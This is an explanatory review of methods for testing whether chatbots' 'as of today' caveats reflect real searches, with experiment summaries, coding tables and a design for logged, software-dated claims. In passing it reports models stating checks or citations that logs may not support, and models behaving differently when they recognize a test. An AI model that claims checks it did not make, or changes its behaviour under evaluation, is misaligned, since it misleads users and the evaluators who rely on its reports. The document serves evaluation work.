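The words "as of today" can come from learned phrasing, a date in the prompt, an estimate or a check, and a reader can't tell which. An evaluator who controls the prompt and the search tool can find out by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the caveat changes. Nobody seems to have published a test like this for "as of" wording that includes tool logs. Two studies cover the wording directly, and several others provide parts of the method.

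### Direct tests of the wording

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, came closest to testing this. They gave 322 real search queries to GPT-4. The answers to 157 of them had changed between 2018 and 2021, and the other 165 had stayed the same. The system prompt gave a knowledge cutoff of September 2021 and a current date of May 12, 2023. They counted every reply that referred to this cutoff or mentioned real-time information. GPT-4 did so for 95% of the queries whose answers had changed and 79% of the others.

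The paper calls these replies abstentions, but one of its sample ChatGPT replies names the US president and then warns that this may have changed. The paper's coding rule would count that reply too, so the percentages measure caveats as well as refusals. At these rates, the answer had changed for about 53% of the questions with a caveat, compared with 49% of the whole set. Among the 43 or so questions without a caveat, it had changed for only about 19%. A reader who saw a caveat therefore learned almost nothing about whether the answer had changed, though a reply without one was mildly reassuring.

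GPT-4 had no search tool, so the 16-point gap can't come from a check. It probably recognized that answers to some kinds of question change. It may also have learned of the changes in training, since they had happened by 2021. Zhang and Choi conclude that GPT-4 overestimates how often it needs to abstain. That may be too harsh, because some of the "unchanged" answers could have changed between 2021 and the date in the prompt. Both dates in the prompt also stayed the same throughout, so we can't tell from the experiment whether GPT-4 copied the cutoff from the prompt or gave it out of habit.

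Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports nearly the opposite behavior in a more recent test. In July 2026, its author asked 15 consumer assistants 50 questions in German and English, 44 of them about facts that had recently changed. The assistants gave 242 outdated or wrong answers, about 18% of their answers on changed facts. These answers had no cutoff warnings and often included a recent date. Qwen, for example, described the iPhone 16 as Apple's current model "(Stand Juli 2026)", meaning "as of July 2026", ten months after the iPhone 17 came out. DeepSeek attached a similar label to a German broadcasting fee that was current, so the label alone doesn't show whether an answer is current.

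This is a single test published on a trade site, and its author describes the counts as directional and didn't count the date labels. The two studies also differ in too many ways to show a trend, since one used a bare model in 2023 and the other used finished products, many of which could search.

### Choosing the questions

The evaluator first needs one set of questions whose answers changed after the model's release and another set whose answers didn't. Paleka and colleagues point out that the release date, unlike the stated cutoff, is a firm upper limit on what a model learned in training, though later updates to its system prompt can add newer information.

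This test needs fresh questions that had a different answer before, so that the evaluator can recognize an outdated reply. Fresh questions are easy to find in the news, but a news event often has no earlier answer. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, drew 2,100 questions from same-day BBC reports over two weeks and put them to six chatbots.

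*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) takes its questions from a better source, a single legal reform. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 by merging 52 and leaving 11 alone. The paper asks which province a place belongs to and records both the old answer and the new one. Places in provinces that kept their names serve as controls, since the questions about them have the same wording and the same kind of answer. For US elections, an evaluator could ask the same question about states that moved their primaries and states that didn't.

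The Search Engine World test had only six controls, including the US minimum wage and the German speed limit. None of the 195 answers to them invented a change. But a model could recognize these as famous, stable facts without checking anything, so they are poor controls for a question about the current version of Android.

One of the six was a good decoy, however. A German commission had recommended raising the broadcasting fee from €18.36 to €18.94, and the press had discussed it widely, but the increase had not been enacted. All 15 assistants correctly answered €18.36. A test of caveats needs decoys like this, along with date controls that ask about a day before the change.

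The sets also need to be fairly large. Phan and Nguyen calculate that their sets of 80 places could detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. This is partly because places in the same old province share an answer, so 80 places from 24 provinces amount to fewer than 80 independent tests. Fifty questions about one state's new election law would have the same problem.

### Coding the caveats and reading the log

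For each reply, the evaluator records what the caveat asserts. One reply can contain several assertions, and each has its own source of evidence:

| What the caveat asserts | Example | Where to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer holds on a date | "As of June 15, the primary is on July 21" | The official record for that date |
| The model's knowledge ends on a date | "My information goes up to August 2025" | The prompt, the developer's documentation and tests of the model |
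| The fact may have changed | "This may have changed" | How often it appears on changed and unchanged facts |
| A check took place | "I checked today" | The tool log |
| No check took place | "I couldn't look this up" | The tool log |
| A source has a certain date | "The county's October 2025 guide lists August 4" | The page that the tool returned |

A single code for "contains a disclaimer" would mix these together, though it can be enough for other purposes. AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* describes a study that looked for explicit statements that the model is not a licensed medical professional. Those statements can be verified without a log, but "I checked today" needs one because it can be false.

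Two people should code a sample without seeing which model wrote each reply. Raw agreement between them can look better than it is when most replies contain a caveat. If each coder marks 90% of replies, they will agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p_e = 0.82$, an agreement of 93% gives a kappa of only 0.61.

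Phan and Nguyen each labeled 200 answers in this way, and their labels agreed with those of their scoring program with kappas of 0.91 and 0.89. Most of the disagreements were over answers that named both provinces, which the program scored by whichever name came first. In about a third of the sampled answers marked "old province first", the human readers thought the final answer was the new province, often given at the end of a long explanation. Coders therefore have to read the whole reply, because a late caveat can reverse the answer.

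The evaluator then compares each assertion with the log. A search counts only if it concerned the fact in question. The log must include the full prompt, because software may have added the fact to the prompt before the model ran. The claim "I checked today" is false if the log contains no matching search, even if the fact is correct. If there was a matching search, the evaluator still has to find out whether the caveat depended on it.

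### Changing one thing at a time

An evaluator can change five things, and each should affect caveats from the four origins differently. When changing the search result, the evaluator can replay the conversation from the moment the tool replies, as Bronder did, so that everything before that moment stays identical.

| Change | Habit | Copied date | Estimate | Check | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
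| Today's date in the prompt moves later | No change | Copied date moves too | Warnings become more common or stronger | Finding stays, but its date may move | Copied date and check, unless the tool supplies its own date |
| Stated cutoff in the prompt moves earlier | No change | Copied cutoff moves too | Warnings become more common or stronger | No change | Habit and check |
| Returned page has an older date | No change | No change | No change | Caveat gives the older date or becomes weaker | Habit, copied date and estimate |
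| Returned page has different content | No change | No change | No change | Dated answer changes | Habit, copied date and estimate |
| Tool fails | No change | No change | No change | "As of today" disappears, or the reply reports the failure | Habit, copied date and estimate |

If today's date moves by one day, a copied date should move with it, but an estimate should barely change. A move of a year should change both.

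An evaluator needs to change the page's content and also break the search tool, because either test alone can miss a fault. A chatbot might add "checked today" whenever its search succeeds but answer from memory. Breaking the tool makes the phrase disappear, so the fault shows only when the page changes and the answer doesn't. Another chatbot might read its answer from the page but add "as of today" out of habit. Its answer changes with the page, but the phrase still appears when the search fails. Changing only the page's date isn't enough either, because a model could copy the date without using anything else on the page.

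The evaluator also has to vary the question within a topic, because none of the five changes separates a fixed rule about topics from an estimate that ignores dates. A model following the officeholder rule in Anthropic's prompts should warn about every governor. A model that estimates might warn about a governor in the last year of a final term but not about one who took office last month.

Earlier experiments suggest that edits to search results should use a plausible new value and replace every copy of the old one, including those in page titles. The test should also include some failures that the tool reports as successes, such as an empty result, since Sethi and colleagues found that models handle those worst.

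### What happens when the dates change

Results depend heavily on where the evaluator puts the date. Of the 67 models that Phan and Nguyen tested, at least 20 had information about the Vietnamese reform. Yet 14 of those 20 answered with only the new province on at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. An outdated answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the new information.

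The researchers then gave the same current date in different places. With reasoning off, when today's date was in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. Starting the question with "as of" and the month reduced such answers in all eight models they compared directly, by 74 percentage points for GPT-6. With reasoning on, this wording eliminated them in seven of eight models.

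If a date in the system prompt has no effect, the model may still respond to a date elsewhere. An evaluator should keep the date in one position while testing other changes, and test positions separately. A tool can also supply the date, but five of six models never called a date tool when the researchers offered one without telling them to use it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of questions and still answered with the old province every time.

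These tests measured answers rather than caveats. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a prompt easily changes the year a model states but hardly affects its verb tenses, so a caveat may reflect a date in the prompt even when the rest of the answer ignores it.

An experiment with the stated cutoff comes from Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*. The standard prompt for Llama-3.2-3B contains a line with a December 2023 cutoff, followed by today's date. The researchers searched for dates that disrupted the model and found some in 1941 and 1963. With these as today's date, the model's scores fell on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. Much of the loss came from refusals. The researchers then changed the cutoff line:

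| Cutoff line | Points lost on MMLU | Points lost on IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Deleted | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |

The loss depends on the exact dates as well as on whether the current date precedes the model's cutoff. Moving the cutoff to 1900 puts it before today's date again and removes most of the loss. But a cutoff in the year 3000, which is still after today's date, also removes 40% to 61% of it. An evaluator who tried only 1900 would miss this and might conclude that the model refuses just because the current date precedes its cutoff. It's safer to move a cutoff in both directions and also delete it.

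In a sample of 25 refusals, six mentioned the date, year or cutoff, and one included the words "as my knowledge stopped in 1963". The model had copied the year in the prompt's line for today's date, not the cutoff. When a date in a caveat matches the prompt, the evaluator should also record which of the prompt's dates it matches.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator asks two models, A and B, about 100 changed facts and 100 unchanged ones and counts warnings such as "this may have changed". Neither model uses a search result, so both give the old answer to every question. The chance that an answer with a warning is outdated is

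$$P(\text{outdated} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are outdated, $h$ is the share of changed facts that get a warning, and $f$ is the share of unchanged facts that get one. In ordinary use, let $p$ be 20%. All these figures are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings on 100 changed facts | 90 | 80 |
| Warnings on 100 unchanged facts | 88 | 10 |
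| Chance that an answer with a warning is outdated | 20% | 67% |
| Chance that an answer without one is outdated | 17% | 5% |

Model A's warnings are nearly useless, although it warns about more of the changed facts than Model B does. The difference between 90 and 88 could also easily be due to chance. Model B's warnings are useful, and a reader could reasonably look up only the answers that carry one.

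But B didn't check anything. If 80 of the changed facts and only 10 of the unchanged ones concern officeholders, a rule to warn about every officeholder produces B's figures. The evaluator can expose this rule by testing B on a matched set of 100 officeholders who have left and 100 who are still in office. B warns about all 200, and the chance that an answer with a warning is outdated falls to 50%.

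A gap that remains after matching still doesn't prove that the caveat reports a check. The model could be using clues such as term limits or a resignation announced before its training ended. Clues like these may explain the results of Elbadry and colleagues' probe.

The same count can also make a good system look bad. A model C might search for every fact, answer all 200 questions correctly and begin each answer with "As of June 15, 2026". It would add a caveat to 100% of both the changed and unchanged facts, so by this measure it would be no better than A. Counting works for warnings, but to test dated answers the evaluator has to change the search results.

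Suppose the evaluator replays 50 of C's conversations with a different value on the returned page, and C's answer changes to match in 46. When the evaluator breaks the search tool, "As of June 15, 2026" disappears in 45. When the conversations are replayed unchanged, the answer or caveat differs in only 2. This would be good evidence that most of C's dated answers depend on its searches. If the phrase still appeared in 48 of 50 cases with the tool broken, it would be stock wording, even though C had looked up the original answers.

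### Repeat runs, wording and hidden prompts

The unchanged replays in that example matter because models often vary without any change. Phan and Nguyen asked four models the same 80 questions three times. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 with no date in the question, only 56% of questions got the same label in all three runs. Overall rates were steadier, moving by up to 10 points. A single run can therefore give a rough rate for a model but says little about any one question. A simple correction is to subtract the usual variation:

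$$D = F_{\text{change}} - F_{\text{repeat}}$$

Here $F_{\text{change}}$ is the share of caveats whose code changes after the edit, and $F_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share whose code changes on an identical rerun. If 12% change when the page has an older date and 9% change on an identical rerun, the page date probably has little effect.

Changing a date also causes variation unrelated to its meaning. Zahran and colleagues gave six open models of 3 to 24 billion parameters tasks that don't depend on the date. Switching between two ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026 typically changed whether the model was right on 6.6% of items. A one-day change did so on 4.3%, about as many as changing how many prompts the computer processed at once. Depending on the model, 38% to 81% of answers differed somewhere in their text. A slightly reworded caveat is therefore not evidence that the model reasoned about the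 date, so the evaluator should compare codes rather than text.

Trying several dates also makes sense, because no single date is neutral. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with dates throughout 2024. A date that raised one model's accuracy was no more likely than chance to raise another's. Answers that changed with the date tended to have low confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, their confidence averaged 42%, compared with 84% for stable answers.

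Adding "as of June 2026" to a question changes its wording as well as its date. To separate the two, Phan and Nguyen also tried a filler phrase with no date. On questions that named the old province, the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that gave the new province first rose from 65% to 92% with the filler alone, so part of an apparent response to a date can be a response to any introductory phrase. On questions that left out the old province, the filler had little effect, but "currently" worked as well as the date for three Claude models.

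Adding a date to the question can also lower accuracy, as it did by about 20 points for Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 on unchanged places, which the models wrongly put in neighboring provinces. *Carpe Diem* (2023) reports that models given questions beginning "As of May 2023" tended to repeat that date when they had to answer with a date. If the right answer to a test question is a date, it should differ from every date in the prompt.

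The prompt may also contain dates that the evaluator didn't put there. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked Qwen3 for today's date through the service OpenRouter, with an empty system prompt and no internet access. Its reply gave the correct date, July 10, 2026, and attributed it to the provided context, so the provider must have added it. GPT-5.1 also gave the correct date with an empty system prompt. Asking for the date this way several times is an easy first step in any test. A correct answer reveals a hidden date, but there may still be one if the model answers incorrectly or refuses.

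Open models can have the same problem, because the template that formats their prompts may insert a date. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation programs and found that none fixes this date by default. Llama 3.1's template uses July 26, 2024 unless the software supplies another date, so a test run in 2026 could produce "as of July 2024" solely because of the template.

Hidden instructions can affect whether a caveat appears. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a user posted what appears to be a hidden message for GPT-5.2, with an instruction to be concise and a low length setting. The text is unconfirmed, but a model given such an instruction might omit a caveat it would otherwise include.

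Reasoning changes how models use dates, so an evaluator should also measure whether a model reasoned rather than trust the setting. Phan and Nguyen set reasoning to off for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 through a reseller, but the models still reasoned on at least 79% of questions. The researchers noticed this by comparing the tokens billed with the length of the visible answer.

### Test recognition, judges and self-reports

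A model that recognizes a test may search more carefully or add more warnings than usual. The edits can reveal the test, for example if a page about Arizona's primary comes from an unfamiliar address or the date in the prompt contradicts every search result. Realistic questions, such as those Gardner's researchers took from search suggestions, make the test harder to recognize. The evaluator can also compare how often the model searches and adds caveats in the test and in ordinary use. A large difference would suggest that the test results don't apply to ordinary use.

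A second model used as a judge can make the same error as the first, either because it learned the same outdated date or because, like Jeffries's verifiers, it was given only the information the first model had. To judge whether an answer is current, it therefore needs the official record, including the date of the change, and people should check a sample of its labels.

A model's answer to "Did you check?" is not reliable evidence of a check, because the answer is also generated text and may not match the log. In tests by Qian and colleagues and by Pęzik and colleagues, models also misreported what they knew and where their knowledge ended.

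Refusals are also an unreliable sign of where a model's knowledge ends. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of how well models recall world events, found that most models refused more often on recent events. But Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, refused unusually often even on events before its reported cutoff. Evaluators can still ask a model whether it checked, if they treat the answer as another claim to compare with the log.

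### Tests without access to logs

Someone using an ordinary chatbot can't replay a search but can try simpler versions of the same tests.

Some apps let users switch web search off. If the chatbot still writes "as of today" with search off, a search can't be the reason for the phrase. Users should run this test in a new chat, because an earlier search result in the conversation could still supply the answer.

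With search on, the most useful step is to open the cited page and look for the claim itself, a publication or revision date, and any notice that a newer page has replaced it. A visible search alone is weak evidence. In the Search Engine World test, Copilot visibly searched the web and still gave 52 outdated or wrong answers out of 100. A missing citation doesn't prove that no search ran, but it leaves the user without a source to check.

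A user can also ask a question they already know the answer to, ideally one about a recent change of the same kind. Someone who wants to know next year's parking permit fee could first ask about a local bus fare that went up last month. If the chatbot gives the old fare "as of today", its date labels on local prices deserve little trust. Asking about a fare that hasn't changed shows whether the chatbot warns about every fare. Passing a few of these tests doesn't establish that the labels are reliable.

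Another option is to repeat the question in a new chat, with different wording or in another language. ChatGPT gave the current tax rate for restaurant meals in Germany when Search Engine World asked in German, but an outdated one when it asked in English. Qwen answered a question about the iPhone correctly in English and incorrectly in German on the same day. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but matching answers are less informative because a chatbot can repeat the same outdated fact every time.

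Finally, the user can put the date in the question: "As of December 5, 2026, what is the fee, and what is the date of the page you found it on?" The first part may lead the model to give newer information it already has, as it did for many models in the Vietnamese test. The user can verify the answer to the second part by opening the page. For a voting deadline or a medicine dose, going straight to the election office or the product label is quicker and safer.

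## What a trustworthy caveat requires

A developer can build a system whose caveats would pass these tests, but the software has to keep enough information to support each date. The failures described so far suggest six requirements:

1. *A rule for when to check*, because models leave available checks unused.
2. *A record of each check*, with the query, the source, its publication date, the retrieval time and the age of the search index (the stored collection of pages that a search service looks through).
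3. *The validity interval*, where known, because an old page can still hold and a new one may not.
4. *A link from each claim to its evidence*, because a search may cover only one of five claims in an answer.
5. *A named state for "could not check"*, because models otherwise tend to fill the gap with an answer.
6. *An expiry date for the result*, because a lookup from last month doesn't support "as of today".

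The index matters because it has its own cutoff. A service that updates its index weekly can miss a change for up to 168 hours, however recent the model is, according to *The Knowledge Cutoff Is a UX Surface, Not a Footnote*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co.

The list is an inference from separate experiments. Nobody seems to have published a test of a system that meets all six requirements.

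### When to check and when a result expires

Looking up every fact that could have changed, as Bronder's rule would require, would trigger many needless searches. A developer could instead weigh the cost of a check against the risk of skipping it, and run the check if

$$p \times H > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the fact has changed since the system's latest evidence, $H$ is the harm from an outdated answer, and $c$ is the cost of a check in the same units. If facts of this kind change $\rho$ times a year on average and the evidence is $t$ years old, then $p = 1 - e^{-\rho t}$, the past-rate formula from Elbadry and colleagues' study. (A probe like theirs might give a better estimate.)

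Suppose a state moves its primary once in twenty years, so $\rho = 0.05$. Ten months after the cutoff, $p$ is about 4%, and a check is worthwhile if the harm is more than about 25 times the effort of checking. If a check takes a few seconds, the harm of missing an election easily exceeds that threshold.

The same formula gives an expiry date. If the developer accepts a chance $q$ that a stored result has changed, the result can last for

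$$L = \frac{-\ln(1-q)}{\rho}$$

With $q$ at 1%, the primary date would last about 73 days. A coach's name at a club that changes coaches every two years would last about seven days. The period should start when the search service copied the page, because the copy may already be old when the chatbot retrieves it.

Averages like these don't account for predictable events. A result about a governor should expire on inauguration day at the latest, and one about a primary should expire sooner than usual while the legislature is considering a bill to move it.

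### When a fact held and when someone recorded it

Two technologies already handle much of this record-keeping. One is the *temporal database*, which keeps the old value when a fact changes, whereas an ordinary database typically overwrites it. A temporal database can also store two periods for each entry. *Valid time* is the period during which the fact held, or its validity interval. *Transaction time* is the period during which the database contained the entry. SQL, the standard language for databases, has supported both since 2011.

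Suppose Arizona's new primary date took effect on February 10, 2026, and the database staff entered it on February 13. (All the dates in this table except the two primary dates are invented.)

| Primary date | In force from | In force until | In the database from | In the database until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 4 | January 1, 2025 | No end recorded | January 5, 2025 | February 13, 2026 |
| August 4 | January 1, 2025 | February 10, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | Present |
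| July 21 | February 10, 2026 | No end recorded | February 13, 2026 | Present |

A chatbot that consulted this database on February 12 would have answered "August 4", which was already outdated because of a three-day delay in data entry. In June, an investigator could establish that July 21 was the date in force on February 12 and that the database still listed August 4 that day. If the staff had overwritten the old entry, the investigator would find only July 21 and might conclude that the model had ignored its search result.

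A record with no end date for a fact is good evidence that the fact still holds only if someone is watching for changes. Incomplete amendment records have misled capable models.

### How old a stored copy is

The other technology is web caching, in which browsers and networks store copies of web pages in *caches* to avoid fetching the same page repeatedly. *HTTP Caching*, the internet standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, sets out when a cache may reuse a copy. A cache that does so without contacting the publisher's server must attach an "Age", an estimate of the seconds since that server produced or last confirmed the page.

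A copy is fresh while its age is below a set lifetime. The publisher can choose the lifetime. If it doesn't, the cache may estimate one, typically 10% of the time since the page last changed, so a page that has stayed the same for 100 days would count as fresh for another ten. After that, the cache normally checks with the server whether the page has changed, and it can keep using the copy if it hasn't.

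A cautious cache calculates the age as

$$\text{age} = \max(t_r - t_g,\; A + \delta) + s$$

where $t_g$ is the time at which the server generated the page, $t_r$ is the time at which the cache received it, $A$ is the age reported by any earlier cache, $\delta$ is the delay in transit, and $s$ is the time in storage since then. A missing $A$ counts as zero. Suppose a server generates a page at noon on June 13, and a second cache receives it a day later with no reported age and stores it for 21 hours. Without the first term, the copy would seem to be about 21 hours old. With it, the age is 45 hours.

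Other rules in the standard would also suit chatbots. If an outdated copy of a page could do damage, such as causing a financial transaction to fail silently, the publisher can require the cache to confirm the copy with the server once it expires. If the cache can't reach the server, it must return an error instead of the old copy. A chatbot could treat voting deadlines the same way, saying that it couldn't check instead of giving an old date. Fielding and colleagues also caution that a missing age doesn't show that the cache contacted the server. Similarly, a chatbot's answer may not have been checked even if it has no caveat.

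But a copy's age doesn't show whether the page is right. A server can confirm today that its page still lists the primary as August 4, months after the state moved it. A system therefore needs the validity interval as well as the copy's age.

### Why software should fill in the date

Even with a complete log, a model that composes its own dates can get them wrong, for example by copying one from the wrong line of the prompt. The software that runs the search has a clock and a log. Web caching has a similar rule: a server without a clock may not set an ordinary expiry date unless a system with a clock supplied it. A chatbot could work like this:

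1. The search tool gives each result an ID and saves it in the log.
2. The model attaches an ID to each claim in its answer but leaves out the date of the evidence.
3. The software compares the claim with the saved passage and inserts the date from the log.
4. If a claim has no ID, or the passage doesn't support it, the software labels it "not checked".

tianpan.co also recommends a label for each claim, to show whether it came from a retrieved document, from training or from an inference that combines them. But the post argues that only the model knows which is which as it writes. The experiments give little reason to rely on that, since models often attach citations to answers from memory, as Abbas and colleagues found. An ID from the model is therefore a claim that the software has to verify.

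Verifying that a page supports an answer takes more than a simple text search. If a page reads "The legislature moved the primary from August 4 to July 21", the search will find August 4, and the software could put a recent date on the old answer.

For facts with a single value, a safer design takes the answer from the record too. The model works out what the user is asking, and the software inserts both the primary date, "July 21", and the date of the evidence from the same database row. That way, the primary date can't come from the model's memory. Somov and colleagues saw a comparable benefit when a tool, rather than the model, computed the verdict from a checklist. The design won't work for an answer like a summary of a court ruling, which has no single value to insert.

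The date that the software inserts has to describe the evidence, not the moment of the reply. Otherwise it is just another stock caveat.

### From a question to a supported sentence

Suppose a voter asks on June 15, 2026, when Arizona's primary is, and the chatbot runs a search. The log entry might look like this (the page and the times are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date asked about | June 15, 2026 |
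| Query | Arizona 2026 primary election date |
| Status | Found |
| Source | State election calendar |
| Publication date | March 2, 2026 |
| Upkeep | The office states that it updates the page after every change |
| Copied by the search service | June 14, 2026, 10:00 p.m. |
| Retrieved by the chatbot | June 15, 2026, 9:12 a.m. |
| Age of the copy | 11 hours 12 minutes |
| Validity interval | From February 10, 2026; no end recorded |
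| Claim and evidence | "The primary is on July 21": line 4 of the calendar |
| Result expires | June 21, 2026 |

The developer has chosen a shorter lifetime here than the formula's 73 days because the election is close. The latest date that the caveat can give depends on whether the publisher maintains the page:

$$d = \begin{cases} \text{date of the copy} & \text{if the publisher keeps the page current} \\ \text{date of publication or last stated review} & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

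Here $d$ is June 14, so the strongest sentence the entry supports is "As of June 14, 2026, Arizona's primary is on July 21, according to the state's election calendar." The sentence names the source because the office might not keep its promise. "As of June 15" would go a few hours beyond the evidence. If the source were a PDF guide with no promise of updates, $d$ would be March 2.

If the search times out, the log contains the query, the time and the status "failed", but no source. The strongest sentence this entry supports is "I tried to look this up today, but the search failed, so I can't confirm the date", which the software can write directly from the status field. The entry doesn't support an "as of" date for the primary. The chatbot could add the date it remembers and its stated cutoff, but for an election it's probably better to leave out the old date and direct the voter to the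 election office. A search that runs properly but finds nothing relevant needs a different status, because the chatbot can then report what it searched.

In a third case, the search finds an undated county page that lists July 21. The log shows when the search service copied the page, so the most the chatbot can say is "An undated county page listed July 21 when the search service copied it on June 14, 2026." June 14 is the date of the copy, and $d$ is unknown. An archive can sometimes narrow the range. For example, if it holds the same text from April, the text is at least that old. Otherwise the chatbot should look for a dated source.

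Undated pages are common. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to extract dates from the pages that AI search services cited for product-ranking queries. They succeeded for 93% of GPT-4o's sources on consumer electronics, but only 43% of Perplexity Sonar Pro's sources on cars. The share may differ for government pages.

When a page gave several dates, their software preferred the publication date to the modification date. That is a cautious choice, because a "last updated" date can change without any review of the content, such as when someone corrects a typo or the site's software rebuilds the page. An editor may also review a page, find nothing to change and leave the old date in place. A log should therefore store the publication, modification and review dates separately, and treat a page as reviewed only if a review is stated.

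### How readers respond

Besides being accurate, a caveat has to affect how readers treat the answer. The available studies cover hedges, confidence labels and general disclaimers rather than "as of" dates, so they are only indirect evidence.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. One group saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", on half of the answers. This group agreed with the system less often than a group that saw no hedges (74.8% against 80.9%) and was more accurate (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. People who saw no AI answers did at least as well as the first-person group, with 74.2%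 accuracy.

The researchers assigned the stock hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was wrong. Yet 102 of the 186 people who saw hedges thought the system had trouble with that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting sources.

The random hedges helped because the system was wrong so often. First-person hedges raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when the system was right. If the same effects held elsewhere, random hedges would lower overall accuracy for systems that were wrong less than about 26% of the time. Gardner's rate of wrong answers on voting questions was 13.9%. This is a rough calculation from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that accurate systems in particular need caveats that depend on the evidence.

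Exact wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they did so 4% of the time when the answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's".

Labels seem to matter less. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Those who saw some indication of confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Differences in trust between types of label disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, which is unsurprising because they then had little use for a label.

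The team's eight interviews are more relevant to caveats about how current an answer is. One participant took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and so saw no need to check the answer. To another, a link made it seem that the system had done research. Readers can therefore infer a check from wording that doesn't mention one.

More detail can also discourage readers from checking for themselves. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers. When the display showed a separate uncertainty score for each step of the reasoning, participants clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when it showed no scores. They also searched the web less, and their accuracy didn't improve. The scores were a model's own unchecked estimates. A detailed log entry beside each claim might also discourage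 checking, which would save readers time but mislead them if the entry were wrong.

### Warnings that readers ignore

Readers may also stop noticing a caveat that appears on every answer. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short advisory texts that had either no disclaimer or one in small type, in bold or in a banner. Placement did not significantly change how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them. The measure is weak because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one. Some participants took disclaimers about AI as a sign of honesty.

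Making people acknowledge a warning may not help either. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested pop-up disclaimers on 669 writers, who had to acknowledge them before editing an AI-written paragraph and again before choosing a version. The disclaimers had no reliable effect on how often people edited the paragraph or preferred it to their own.

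Web caching once had a "Warning" field for problems such as an outdated copy. Fielding and colleagues dropped it from the standard because software rarely generated it or showed it to users, and because other fields, such as the age, held much of the same information. This suggests that chatbot software could store the dates for every claim and show them next to it, but reserve prominent warnings for failed checks, undated sources and expired results. Warnings would then be rare enough to notice, and each would give the reader a specific reason to look further.

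### Costs, gaps and unused results

Checks take time and money. tianpan.co estimates that a small model could decide whether a question is time-sensitive in 80 to 150 milliseconds, but gives no source. The search itself would take longer. Expiry dates reduce the number of checks by letting users share a result until it expires. If 10,000 voters ask about Arizona's primary in a week and the result stays valid for seven days, one lookup can serve them all. Fewer users can share a result about the polling place for a particular address. Some answers will still go out without a check, and the software can label them as unchecked.

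Logs can also be incomplete. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that services routinely log queries and answers, but that it doesn't appear to be standard practice to record whether experts would accept the cited sources. In its data, web-search answers with questionable sources were no worse in fluency, relevance or scope, so a reviewer who looked only at those qualities would miss the problem. The log needs to record who publishes the source and whether they have authority over the fact. If a field is blank, the software should treat it as unknown. For example, if a search tool doesn't report when it copied a page, the software can't assume that the copy is new.

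The hardest thing to show is that the model used what it retrieved, because a log entry proves only that a passage reached the model. For dates, prices and names, the developer can largely solve this by inserting the value directly from the record. For longer answers, the developer can replay a sample of logged conversations with altered pages and publish the share of answers that change to match. The log needs to contain the full prompt and the text of each result, not just links, because the linked pages may have changed by the time anyone runs the test.
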